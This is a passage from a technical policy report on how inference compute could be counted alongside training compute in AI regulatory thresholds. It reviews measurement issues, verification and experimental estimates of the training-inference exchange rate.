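| Same problem in non-reasoning mode, 2,000 tokens | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 15 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Fixed budget of 10,000 tokens | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |

Model A is the same in all four rows, but its results differ by a factor of 46. Two are above the EU threshold and two are below it.

Pistillo and Villalobos in effect use one forward pass as the baseline. This is easy to calculate from a model's size, but it means that almost any written answer counts as excess inference.

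If i_0 is the inference compute used for a typical reply, the definition must specify whose replies count. If they are the model's own, a model that always reasons at length has i equal to i_0 and gets no adjustment, even though it relies on inference more than any other. If i_0 is instead a market average, somebody has to survey the market, and the average will rise as reasoning models spread. Updating i_0 would then lower every model's effective compute at once, while leaving it unchanged would push ordinary models towards the threshold.

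The non-reasoning mode gives the cleanest comparison, because the same model answers the same problem with and without extended reasoning. But this only works for models that have such a mode. A developer could withdraw the mode, or train the model to write longer answers when reasoning is off, which would raise i_0 and lower effective compute.

A fixed token budget is arbitrary, as is the 10²⁵ threshold, but it can spare the regulator from having to know the model's size. If i and i_0 both count tokens from the same model and each token takes the same compute, the compute per token cancels out of i / i_0. Developers divide text into tokens differently, so the unit isn't perfectly uniform, but at r = 0.7 a 20% difference in token counts changes effective compute by only about 14%.

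### Converting tokens into FLOP

If the law fixes i_0 in FLOP, or if tokens differ in the compute they require, the regulator has to convert tokens into operations. The rule of 2N operations per token is only a starting point. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses several complications, although it is about training.

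For *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only a few of their subnetworks for each token, N counts only the active parameters, as Erben and colleagues recommend. Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B, for example, has 480 billion parameters, of which 35 billion are active. Counting all of them would overstate the compute per token by a factor of about 14. With i_0 fixed in FLOP and r = 0.7, that would raise effective compute about sixfold, unless the cap limited the increase.

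The 2N formula leaves out *attention*, the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. In a standard design, attention adds a fraction n / (6d) to the usual 2N operations for a token preceded by n others, where d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token internally. For a model like Model A, d might be about 10,000, so attention would double the operations per token after 60,000 tokens of text. The omission usually matters little for training runs. Erben and colleagues compare the simple formula with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and find a difference of about 6%, partly because only around 5% of the training used very long texts. The omission matters more for an agent working with a large collection of files.

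*Caching* makes a bigger difference. At each step, an agent sends the model the whole history of its work. The provider can store the intermediate results for the old part, called the *key-value cache*, and calculate only the new part. If an agent based on Model A takes 50 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model receives 2,000 tokens in the first step, 4,000 in the second and 100,000 in the last. The total is 2.55 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new.

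Without a cache, processing these tokens takes 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at 2N each. With a perfect cache it takes 1.8 × 10¹⁶, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ with attention included. If i_0 is a 1,000-token reply and the regulator leaves attention out, Model A's effective compute is 10²⁶ FLOP when cached tokens count in full and 2.5 × 10²⁵ when they don't count, even though the agent produces the same work. For a measure of capability, it might be better to count each token once, whether or not a cache was available. The law would then have to specify that the measure is not a count of the operations performed.

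The formula should include answers that are generated but not used, because the rejected attempts in repeated sampling help improve the result. Other discarded work does not improve quality. For example, some providers speed up a large model by having a small draft model guess the next few tokens. The large model checks the guesses together, and the wrong ones are discarded. A chip's operation count includes those wrong guesses, but a count of delivered tokens does not. Ansari considered including a mechanism to account for draft models in his review but dropped it after finding at most one academic source and no commercial product.

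Several agents may also work on one task. If ten agents each use the reference amount on parts of the same problem, the task has used ten times that amount, and Model A's effective compute is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Effective compute stays at 10²⁴ FLOP if the agents work on ten unrelated problems, even though the provider's token counts could be identical in both cases.

Calls to other models are even harder to measure, because the formula contains only one model's training compute. Suppose Model A passes a difficult step to a stronger model run by another company. Model A's developer probably doesn't know how many active parameters the stronger model has, so it can't convert the tokens to FLOP. Even if it could, a FLOP from the stronger model presumably improves the answer more than a FLOP from Model A. A regulator could calculate effective compute separately for each model and take the highest figure.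 Erben and colleagues recommend a similar rule for the training compute of models built out of several existing ones, but admit that developers could use it to hide compute.

### How much inference a coding agent uses

The most detailed recent measurements are in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* by Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026). They ran eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, as agents on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and each model tried every problem four times.

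On average, a software repair problem took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chatbot conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many as a coding question answered in a single reply. The problem that used the most tokens took around 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. At r = 0.7, the adjustment reaches its cap of 2 orders of magnitude once inference is 720 times the reference amount. If the reference were a chatbot conversation about code and the law counted raw tokens, routine software repair would be enough to give a model the largest possible adjustment.

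Raw token counts exaggerate the difference in FLOP, though. Bai and colleagues found that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, tokens read from the cache were the largest category in every phase of the work. They were even the largest part of the bill, although an output token cost roughly 80 times as much as a token read from the cache.

Token use also varied between runs of the same model on the same problem. The longest of the four runs typically used twice as many tokens as the shortest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. At r = 0.7, a twofold difference changes effective compute by a factor of 1.6, and a 30-fold difference by a factor of about 11.

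Accuracy rose modestly from the run that used the fewest tokens to the run that used the next fewest, then levelled off. In runs that used more tokens, agents more often reopened and re-edited files they had already worked on. Across models, Kimi-K2 used the most tokens and had the lowest accuracy, while GPT-5 did well with few. A formula based on actual token use would therefore add the most to the effective compute of the agent that did the most unproductive work. This doesn't refute the idea of an exchange rate, since a run may be long because it went wrong, which is different from deliberately giving a model more compute. But a regulator who looks only at usage logs can't distinguish the two.

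Users also affect the count through the instructions they write. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that replacing a full task specification with a plain prose description increased token use by 29.7%, again on problems from SWE-bench Verified. At r = 0.7, that would raise effective compute by 20%.

The developer can't rely on a forecast of token use either. Bai and colleagues had each model inspect the problem and estimate its own token use before starting. The correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39 at best, and every model tended to underestimate. Human ratings of difficulty also predicted token use only weakly. An average over hundreds of fixed problems should vary far less than any single run, which is a reason to measure i on a benchmark instead of in everyday use.

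### Who can check the figures

Much of the raw data already exists, because providers charge by the token. Ansari examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026 and rated how close various monitoring and verification methods are to use. These are the ones that bear most directly on the inference term:

| Method | What it would provide | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
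| Token counts for each request | input and output tokens | currently deployable |
| Separate counts of cached and reasoning tokens | most of what a conversion into FLOP needs | currently deployable |
| Logs of active subnetworks in mixture-of-experts models | the kind of work the model is doing | near-term (2–3 years) |
| Secure hardware that certifies what it ran | evidence that the stated model did the work | near-term |
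| Cryptographic proof of each calculation | proof without revealing the model or the input | requires research (5–10 years) |
| Energy use per request | an independent physical check | speculative |

A rating of "currently deployable" means that the technology is in commercial use. Ansari says it doesn't guarantee honest figures. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of Ansari's twenty mechanisms and gave the same rating to five.

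Reasoning token counts are especially hard for outsiders to check, because several providers show customers only a summary of the reasoning. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a request in which the customer paid for 2,624 reasoning tokens they could not see. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that a provider could inflate such counts to charge more, and calls for audits of whether the reported number is plausible given the question and the answer.

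Under a compute threshold, the provider would want to report too few tokens instead of too many. Its invoices would then be useful evidence, since the regulator could compare the tokens reported with the tokens billed. But invoices don't help with flat-rate subscriptions or with a developer's own use of its model. A plausibility check would also have to accept a wide range of token counts if the amount of hidden reasoning varies from run to run as much as agents' token use does.

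Cloud companies' records offer a partly independent source of data on inference compute, as they do for training compute. For training, Erben and colleagues propose that developers report two estimates, one based on the model's parameters and one on the use of the chips. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, but a difference of more than a factor of ten would be treated as evidence of non-compliance. For inference, a tenfold tolerance would be too wide. If Model A used 100 times the reference amount and its provider reported ten times, its calculated effective compute would fall from 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold.

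Cloud records are also less informative about inference. A large training run stands out because it occupies thousands of closely connected chips for weeks, while a provider can spread inference over many smaller sites. Erben and colleagues add that monitoring tools can't separate each process's use of a chip when several run at once. A provider typically serves many customers from the same chips, so hardware logs can't show how much compute one task received. The logs can give an upper limit on total deployment compute, and dividing that by the reported number of tasks gives a rough check on the average compute per task. But a few extremely heavy tasks barely affect the average, as the example of one task in 10,000 showed.

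Erben and colleagues mention two obstacles that would also apply to inference. Around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and some developers are closely tied to their cloud company or part of the same firm, so that company isn't really an independent second source.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, so the developer has no logs of most use. Hosting companies see their own customers' use, but nobody collects figures from people who run the model on their own machines. Ansari based his readiness ratings on commercial providers and treats local use as a gap in their coverage.

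Heavy inference on a single task doesn't need a conspicuous amount of hardware. If Model A used 10,000 times the compute of an ordinary reply, it would use 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A server with eight A100 chips could do this in about 12 minutes at full rated speed, and perhaps in a few hours in practice. Executive Order 14110 required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The server's rated speed is 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 1/40,000 of that threshold.

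Ord expects growing reliance on inference to make open-weight models somewhat less important overall, because users who download them must still pay for the compute. But as with stolen models, that cost hardly matters to someone who has only a few difficult problems to solve.

A law could assume that somebody will run every open-weight model with as much inference as is useful, and add the full span to its training compute. With S = 2, this would lower the EU threshold for open-weight models to 10²³ FLOP, which the Commission uses as a rough guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. If the law instead counted only the inference that the developer provides, releasing the weights without offering a service would reduce the adjustment to zero, even though the developer would have no control over how the model is used.

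A benchmark measurement before release avoids both results. The developer would run the model on a fixed set of problems at a level of inference set by the regulator and report the compute used per problem. A regulator with the weights could repeat the test. However, the test would not measure how people use the model, and by setting the level of inference, the regulator would largely be choosing i.

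### Privacy

Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs does. A token count by itself reveals little, but adding up the compute for a whole task requires working out which requests belong together. That means following an account over time and probably reading some of what the user wrote. The tasks that use the most inference may well be a company's most confidential research.

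Under current retention rules, according to Ansari, OpenAI deletes its abuse-monitoring logs after 30 days by default and lets approved customers opt for no retention, while Google's standard period is 90 days. A provider would presumably keep the token totals for its accounts, but an auditor could not reconstruct the tasks after the content is deleted.

Providers could group the requests themselves and send the regulator only a distribution, such as the number of tasks above 100 or 1,000 times the reference amount, so no customer's work would leave the company. But to verify the distribution, an auditor would need to see at least a sample of the underlying requests before the provider deleted them.

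## How the exchange rate is measured in controlled experiments

The cleanest estimates of r and S for use in a law come from experiments on families of models that differ, as far as possible, only in scale.

### From a grid of scores to an exchange rate

The method has four steps:

1. Train several models with the same design and the same kind of data, but with different amounts of compute.
2. Run every model on the same problems at several inference budgets, such as 1, 10 and 100 attempts per problem.
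3. Fit a function to the scores and draw its iso-performance curves, with training compute on one axis and inference compute on the other, both on logarithmic scales.
4. Read r from the slope of a curve, and S from the amount of training compute that the useful part of the curve covers.

Suppose that three compute-optimal models get these scores, which are invented:

| Training compute | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
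|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 10% | 18% | 24% | 26% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 22% | 32% | 40% | 43% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 40% | 52% | 61% | 65% |

The largest model scores 40% with one attempt, and the middle model reaches the same score with 100 attempts. The smallest has almost stopped improving at 26%, so it will probably never reach 40%. For a score of 40%, extra attempts can therefore replace at least one order of magnitude of training compute, but probably not two.

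The value of r depends on the baseline. The middle model uses 100 times its own ordinary inference to save 1 OOM of training compute, which gives r = 0.5. But its tokens take about 3.2 times less compute than the largest model's, so its 100 attempts use only 32 times as much compute as the largest model's single attempt. That is 1.5 OOM, which gives r = 0.67. For compute-optimal models in general,

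1 / r (model's own baseline) = 1 / r (larger model's baseline) + 1/2

A statute would need the higher rate if i_0 were the same number of FLOP for every model, and the lower rate if i_0 were the compute each model uses for an ordinary reply. At 10,000 times i_0, using the wrong rate would change effective compute by almost 0.7 OOM. The rate of 0.7 used so far for Model A came from a chart that counts samples, so it applies when i_0 is set separately for each model. With a fixed i_0, Model A's rate would be about 1.1.

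The value of S also depends on the choice of cutoff, because returns usually fade gradually. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), the Epoch AI review behind Pistillo and Villalobos's legal proposal, counts only the stretch where the exchange rate is better than 6 to 1. A stricter cutoff would shorten every span in the review.

### Tree search in the board game Hex

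*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) includes an early measurement as a side result. Jones studied Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and try to connect their sides of the board. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns a game by playing against itself. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations, and the network evaluates every position, or node, in the tree. Inference compute is proportional to the number of nodes, so it is easy to vary.

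Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 snapshots along the way. Every network searched 64 nodes per move during training. To measure the trade-off between training and inference compute, Jones had a selection of the 9 × 9 snapshots play with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. Jones scored them with Elo ratings, which predict the chance that one player beats another.

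Ten times more training compute made up for about 15 times less inference compute, until the search was down to a single node. The base-10 logarithm of 15 is 1.18, so r is 1 / 1.18, or 0.85. Expanding the search from 1 to 512 nodes adds 2.7 OOM of inference compute, which at this rate would replace roughly 2.3 OOM of training compute.

Jones had assumed that inference needed much less compute than training and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. That argument isn't specific to Hex, but the largest training runs in the experiment used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, 100 million times less than the EU threshold. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which fits a different type of curve to one of Jones's networks, estimates that each node takes about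 4.1 million FLOP. A search of 512 nodes then takes about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP, roughly 1% of what Model A needs for one token.

Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the experiment. They modelled playing strength as the sum of two S-shaped curves, one in training compute and one in the number of nodes. To isolate the effect of search, they fitted this model only to networks whose size and training length followed a single rule.

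Even within one game and one technique, the exchange rate r varied by a factor of more than two, depending on the standard of play. Among weak players, saving 1 OOM of training compute took a little more than 1.6 OOM of inference compute, so r was about 0.6. Among strong players, saving 1.6 OOM of training compute took 1.1 OOM of inference compute, so r was about 1.45. Close to perfect play, the trade-off disappeared because larger networks could not reach that level without a larger search.

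### Overtraining and pruning

Two of the techniques in Villalobos and Atkinson's review work in the opposite direction, using more training to make inference cheaper.

A developer *overtrains* a model by giving it fewer parameters and more data than the compute-optimal split. Villalobos and Atkinson calculate from a published scaling law for language models that about 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) of extra training compute can save 0.7 OOM of inference compute without loss of performance. They point out that this can't help a developer whose models already use the least training compute possible for their performance.

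*Pruning* removes the parameters that matter least. The version in the review sets the smallest 20% of them to zero, resets the others to their starting values, trains the network again and repeats. If each round removes a fraction x of the remaining parameters, n rounds multiply the training compute by

(1 − (1 − x)ⁿ) / x

If each round of pruning removes 20% of the remaining parameters (x = 0.2), about ten rounds leave 10% of the original number. The network then takes 4.5 times as much compute to train as the unpruned network and a tenth as much to run. The data came from image recognition networks. Larger networks could lose more of their parameters, but Villalobos and Atkinson suspect that this was because they were overfitting, and don't expect larger networks to have this advantage on harder tasks.

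The extra compute in both techniques is training compute, which existing rules count, so neither technique creates a loophole in a training threshold. A regulator might need to check that the developer included every round of pruning.

### Repeated sampling with costly and with cheap checking

For repeated sampling, Villalobos and Atkinson relied mainly on published results from AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. AlphaCode can write many programs for one problem, and how much this improves its results depends on how many it may submit.

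When checking programs takes a lot of resources, a filter picks ten of the generated programs, and AlphaCode succeeds if at least one of them works. The filter sometimes discards the correct program, so generating more programs eventually stops helping. Villalobos and Atkinson found that extra inference compute could replace at most about 1 OOM of training compute, and that this took an extra 1.45 OOM of inference compute, so r is about 0.69 and S is about 1.

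This rate compares the small model's inference compute with that of a larger model. The small model needs about 3 OOM more inference than it ordinarily uses to match a model with ten times its training compute, and measuring the rate that way would make r only 0.33. About half an OOM of the difference arises because the small model uses less compute per token. The rest is probably because the larger model also gets ten submissions, which take ten times the inference of a single answer.

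When checking takes little compute, an automatic test can try every program, and one success is enough, however many fail. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that 6 OOM of extra inference compute could then replace 3 OOM of training compute, so r is 0.5 and S is 3. Small models could save up to 2 OOM of training compute by using 3 to 4 OOM more inference compute, while models close to perfect accuracy could save 4 OOM by using 6 OOM more.

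They warn that these figures come from extending the fitted curve over twice the range of the data. They also found that the gains of Minerva, a language model for mathematics, levelled off even when a single correct sample counted as a success. If AlphaCode's gains also levelled off with enough samples, the model behind the estimate of 3 OOM would be wrong. They have "low confidence" in the result, which would be a weak basis for a figure in a statute.

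### Three shapes of iso-performance curve

From these results, Villalobos and Atkinson distinguish three kinds of trade-off:

| If only one kind of compute increases | Span as models grow | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| gains level off | stays the same | overtraining |
| gains level off | shrinks near perfect scores | tree search; programming with few submissions |
| gains continue | grows | programming with unlimited submissions |

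The classification is tentative. The researchers' own measurement for programming with few submissions showed no change in the span, although the data covered only a small range of model sizes. They expect spans to stay constant while models are far from mastering a task and to shrink as models approach perfect scores. A fixed S, as in the multiplicative formula, would suit only the constant case. On a benchmark that models have nearly mastered, the formula would count inference that no longer replaces any training.

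The spans from different techniques can also add up. In Hex, combining tree search with changes to the balance between network size and training data gave a span close to the sum of their separate spans. Villalobos and Atkinson think this is unusual because many techniques work in similar ways and interfere with each other. They expect combinations to save at most 2 to 3 orders of magnitude, unless solutions are easy to verify.

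The review's general rules of thumb are therefore partly judgement. For most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts, 1 to 2 OOM of extra inference should save about 1 OOM of training. Savings of 2 OOM are expected only for tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts, although Pistillo and Villalobos later used that figure for general capabilities. The review gives no measured rate for *chain of thought*, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. At the time, there was little data on how the gains grow with more inference, and developers usually either used the technique or didn't, without varying the amount.

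Later work has reused the estimates without remeasuring them. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, represents the trade-off with a slope and a maximum amount of inference, and cites the 2023 review for the limit of 1 to 2 orders of magnitude per technique.

### Easy and hard questions

An average over a benchmark can hide large differences between its questions. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 questions from MATH, a benchmark of secondary-school competition problems. They had the model attempt each question 2,048 times and sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by its success rate.

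The researchers used extra inference in two ways. In the first, a version of the model trained to correct mistakes revised its answers. In the second, a search program built solutions step by step while another model, the *verifier*, estimated whether each step was likely to lead to a correct answer. The best strategy depended on how difficult the problem was, so the researchers chose one for each difficulty level. This gave about the same results as ordinary repeated sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute.

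They then compared the small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters, the same amount of training data and only one attempt per question. To make the comparison fair, they gave both models the same total compute for training and all expected use. If X is the small model's training compute and Y its ordinary inference compute over all use, a model M times larger needs M × (X + Y). The small model can match that total by multiplying its inference by a factor f, where

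X + f × Y = M × (X + Y)

Because training takes three times as much compute per token as inference, X / Y is 3 / R, where R is the number of tokens in use divided by the number in training. Solving for f gives

f = M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

With M = 14, the small model can use the following multiples of its ordinary inference:

| Tokens in use per training token (R) | Inference available to the small model (f) |
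|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

On easy questions, the small model generally did better than the large one, even when R was 22. On hard questions, the large model tended to do better when expected use was high. On the hardest fifth of questions, extra inference helped very little at any budget. Snell and colleagues conclude that training and inference compute are not exchangeable one for one.

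The experiment puts limits on r, though it doesn't trace a full iso-performance curve. The models' training compute differs by 1.15 OOM. On easy questions, giving the small model 16 times its own baseline inference compute (1.2 OOM) was enough to make up for this difference, so r was at least 0.96 relative to that baseline. On the hardest questions, both r and S were close to zero.

More search could reduce the score, because on easy questions a strong search program sometimes found wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. An iso-performance curve can therefore bend backwards, and a formula that always adds effective compute for more inference would rate the model higher even when the extra inference made its answers worse.

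The comparison probably favours inference in some respects. Snell and colleagues did not count the compute used to determine difficulty, although the 2,048 attempts alone come to eight times the largest budget in the table. The large model also had 14 times more parameters but was trained on no additional data, which is seldom the best use of 14 times more training compute.

*GSM-Infinite* (2025) also found that the benefit of repeated sampling depended on difficulty. It used arithmetic problems with an adjustable number of steps, and repeated sampling helped most on the shorter ones. The overall score across all lengths rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples. If scores also rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, r is the slope for inference divided by the slope for training. Pooling the results this way gives a single value of r for the benchmark,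 but that value may not be accurate for either the short problems or the long ones.

### A joint scaling law for training and sampling

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports the most systematic recent experiment. The researchers tested 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters, including 21 they had overtrained themselves, on eight tasks covering simple knowledge, reasoning and language understanding. They used the probability that each model assigned to the correct answer to calculate its chance of getting at least one right answer in k attempts. This measure of success assumes that a perfect checker can identify the right answer without using any compute.

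Their *Train-to-Test* scaling law extends the formula from which the rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes:

Loss = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + G / kᵍ

The loss is the negative logarithm of the chance of success, averaged over questions, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts. E is the part of the loss that remains however large N, D and k become. The other constants come from fitting the formula to the data.

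With unlimited attempts, the last term disappears, but the terms for parameters and data stay the same. To reach a particular loss L, a model must therefore have at least

N = (A / (L − E))^(1/a) and D = (B / (L − E))^(1/b)

More attempts can make up for a smaller model or less training data only down to a minimum model size (N) and a minimum amount of data (D). The required training compute, 6 × N × D, therefore has a minimum above zero, and even unlimited sampling can replace only part of the training.

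The size of the span follows in a few steps. If the developer always chooses the best split between N and D, the two training terms combine into one, K / C_Tᶜ, where K is a constant and c = ab / (a + b). Compare a model that gets one attempt with a smaller model, trained with C_min, that gets an unlimited number. They have the same loss when

K / C_minᶜ = K / C_Tᶜ + G

Let q be the larger model's sampling term with one attempt, G, divided by its training term, K / C_Tᶜ. Then

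S = log (C_T / C_min) = (1 / c) × log (1 + q)

Roberts and colleagues do not report the fitted constants, so their law gives no numerical value for S. The table uses illustrative values of c = 0.15, g = 0.15 and q = 1 to compare a smaller model given many attempts with a larger model given one. The inference column also accounts for the smaller model using less compute per token.

| Attempts | Training compute saved | Additional inference compute | Average r |
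|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 OOM | 0.63 OOM | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1.17 OOM | 1.41 OOM | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 1.44 OOM | 2.28 OOM | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 1.62 OOM | 3.19 OOM | 0.51 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.82 OOM | 5.09 OOM | 0.36 |
| unlimited | 2.01 OOM | unlimited | 0 |

In the formula, the rate r falls from the start instead of staying constant up to a sudden cap. The cutoff of 6 to 1 would put the span at about 1.6 OOM instead of 2.0. The multiplicative formula could roughly match the curve, but its r would be too low for small increases in inference and too high for larger ones.

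The span isn't constant either. Ten times more training compute shrinks the larger model's training term but leaves G the same, so in this example S rises from 2.0 to about 2.5. The law also implies that a model with one attempt can never get below a loss of E + G, however much it is trained. No single-attempt model matches a loss below that, so the amount of training that sampling replaces has no limit.

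In another test, Roberts and colleagues compared models with the same training compute, 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the same inference compute. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters had a success rate of 49.9%. The best model from the conventional range of sizes, with 455 million parameters, reached 27.3%. The inference compute was enough for about 27 attempts by the small model and about two by the large one. Any formula that uses only C_T and i would give both models the same effective compute.

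Developers already overtrain. Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, or 889 per parameter, which is 44 times the rule of thumb of 20 per parameter. Roberts and colleagues recommend overtraining to anyone who plans to use repeated sampling. If developers follow that advice, an exchange rate measured on compute-optimal models may understate how much their models gain from additional inference compute.

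The law predicted the loss of the newly overtrained models well, with an average error of 2.8%. But the forecasts extend to 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, almost 400,000 times as much as the largest run used. The tasks, which include naming the capital of Egypt, are also much simpler than the work that concerns legislators.

### How firm the limit is

The finite span depends on adding the sampling term to the training terms. If the terms multiplied instead, the law might be

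Loss = K / (C_Tᶜ × kᵍ)

Then r would equal g / c on the model's own baseline at every point, and S would be infinite, which is the uncapped power law.

If a model has any chance of answering a question correctly, its probability of at least one success in k attempts approaches 100% as k grows, and its loss approaches zero. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so even a very poor model would succeed with unlimited attempts and a perfect checker. The additive law instead predicts that each model's loss levels off above zero, so it can be a good approximation only over a limited range of k.

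When the chance of success on each attempt, p, is very small, succeeding can take too many attempts to be practical. At p = 10⁻⁶, an even chance of at least one success takes about 700,000 attempts, and at p = 10⁻²⁰ it takes about 7 × 10¹⁹. A legal cap could reflect the largest number of attempts anyone could afford, but that number would rise as computing got cheaper.

The experimental evidence is mixed. According to *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), earlier studies found that the loss of a given model falls as a simple power of k, with no floor. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, examined how training and sampling interact. They used the Pythia family, eight model sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and had the models solve 128 school mathematics problems with up to 10,000 attempts each. For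 every k, they fitted a separate curve to the loss:

Loss = E₀ + C₀ / C_T^α

If the additive law were right, a larger k would reduce only E₀. E₀ did fall, to practically zero after 100 attempts, but the exponent α also rose from 0.12 to 0.38, and C₀ increased by about four orders of magnitude. So extra training had a different effect on a model that made many attempts, and neither simple addition nor simple multiplication describes the results. Roberts and colleagues worked with easier tasks and smaller models, which may be why addition was good enough for them.

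Schaeffer and colleagues also checked how well small models predict large ones. Forecasts for up to 100 attempts were reliable only if they used models within about 2 OOM of the target's training compute. For 10,000 attempts, the limit was about 1.5 OOM. If these limits held at larger scales, measuring r for models near the EU threshold would require a family of models whose largest member was trained with at least 10²³ FLOP, which few university laboratories could afford.

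### Longer reasoning and repeated layers

All these experiments vary the size of a search, the number of attempts or the number of revisions. Reasoning models mostly use extra inference compute to write longer answers, for which there is less controlled evidence. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) notes that inference still has no universal scaling law. The methods work in different ways, and the results depend on the difficulty of the problem, the accuracy of the feedback and the settings used to generate text.

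*Kinetics* (2025) compares reasoning models of different sizes from Alibaba's Qwen3 series. Earlier comparisons had suggested that longer reasoning was a good use of compute for models of all sizes. *Kinetics* measures resource use in a way that accounts for the key-value cache, which doesn't shrink in proportion to the model, and small models looked much less efficient on this measure. Below 14 billion parameters, using a larger model was better than adding more attempts. A regulator who counted only 2N operations per token would therefore get a more favourable exchange rate for small models than their actual resource use justifies. *Kinetics* varies model size instead of training compute, so it does not give a value of r.

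Outsiders can vary a frontier model's inference compute but not its training compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) ran several generations of commercial models with increasing token budgets. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the scores of all six models tested levelled off within 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the older models' scores levelled off sooner, while most later models kept improving. These results show roughly how much inference is useful, but measuring how much training it replaces would require comparison with a more heavily trained model of the same family.

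A model can also use more inference compute by passing each token through the same layers several times. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) found that extra loops reduced prediction error, but that the error levels off above a fixed minimum, so this technique also has a finite span. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) reports that, for the same training compute, looped models tend to be worse than ordinary ones at recalling facts but match or beat them at reasoning. This agrees with Villalobos and Atkinson's view that extra inference helps less on tasks that require specific knowledge.

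*There Is No Free Loop* (2026) continued training a model with 0.8 billion parameters, once with loops and once without. After 5 billion tokens, the ordinary version would have needed 1.18 times as many tokens to match the looped one. But the looped version used about 1.16 times as much compute per token, so the loops saved less than 2% of the additional training compute, and they had saved none earlier in training. If the loops also increase inference compute by 16%, the saving after 5 billion tokens gives an r of about 0.1.

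### The measured values of r and S

The table uses the larger model's inference as the baseline unless it says otherwise.

| Source and technique | r | S, in OOM of training compute | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, tree search in Hex | 0.85 | about 2.3 over the tested range | board game; at most about 10¹⁷ FLOP of training |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, tree search in Hex | 0.6 for weak play, 1.45 for strong play | up to 1.6; zero near perfect play | same game |
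| Villalobos and Atkinson, sampling with costly checking | 0.69 | 1 | one programming system |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, sampling with cheap checking | 0.5 to 0.67 | 2 to 4 | extrapolated over twice the range of the data |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, overtraining and pruning | none | none | save inference compute, not training compute |
| Snell and colleagues, easy questions | at least 0.96 (own baseline) | at least 1.15 | one comparison with a larger model |
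| Snell and colleagues, hardest questions | about 0 | about 0 | difficulty defined by the small model's own success rate |
| Roberts and colleagues, sampling with a perfect checker | falls as attempts increase | finite if one attempt can reach the target; no value published | fewer than 1 billion parameters |
| *There Is No Free Loop*, repeated layers | about 0.1 | not measured | counts only additional training |

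Where extra inference helps at all, most values of r lie between 0.5 and 1. Measured against a model's own baseline, the two sampling rates from Villalobos and Atkinson would be lower, at about 0.5 when checking takes many resources and 0.4 to 0.5 when it takes few. The values of S vary much more, from zero to 4 OOM, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could have an effective compute anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

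None of these experiments trained a family of reasoning models at several scales and varied the length of their reasoning. Researchers running such an experiment would have to decide how to count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, since it uses training compute but also determines how much the model gains from inference compute. One 2026 estimate uses public benchmark data to avoid the cost of new training runs, but the models it compares differ in more than scale.

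## Whether one rate holds across tasks, model families and time

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs many models on the same tests and records how many tokens each one generates. Researchers can use such records to estimate an exchange rate without training any models. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) did this for recent models, including reasoning models, in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. He wanted to know whether heavy inference would undermine the training compute threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he held a fellowship. The treaty would ban training runs above that threshold.

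### An exchange rate from public test results

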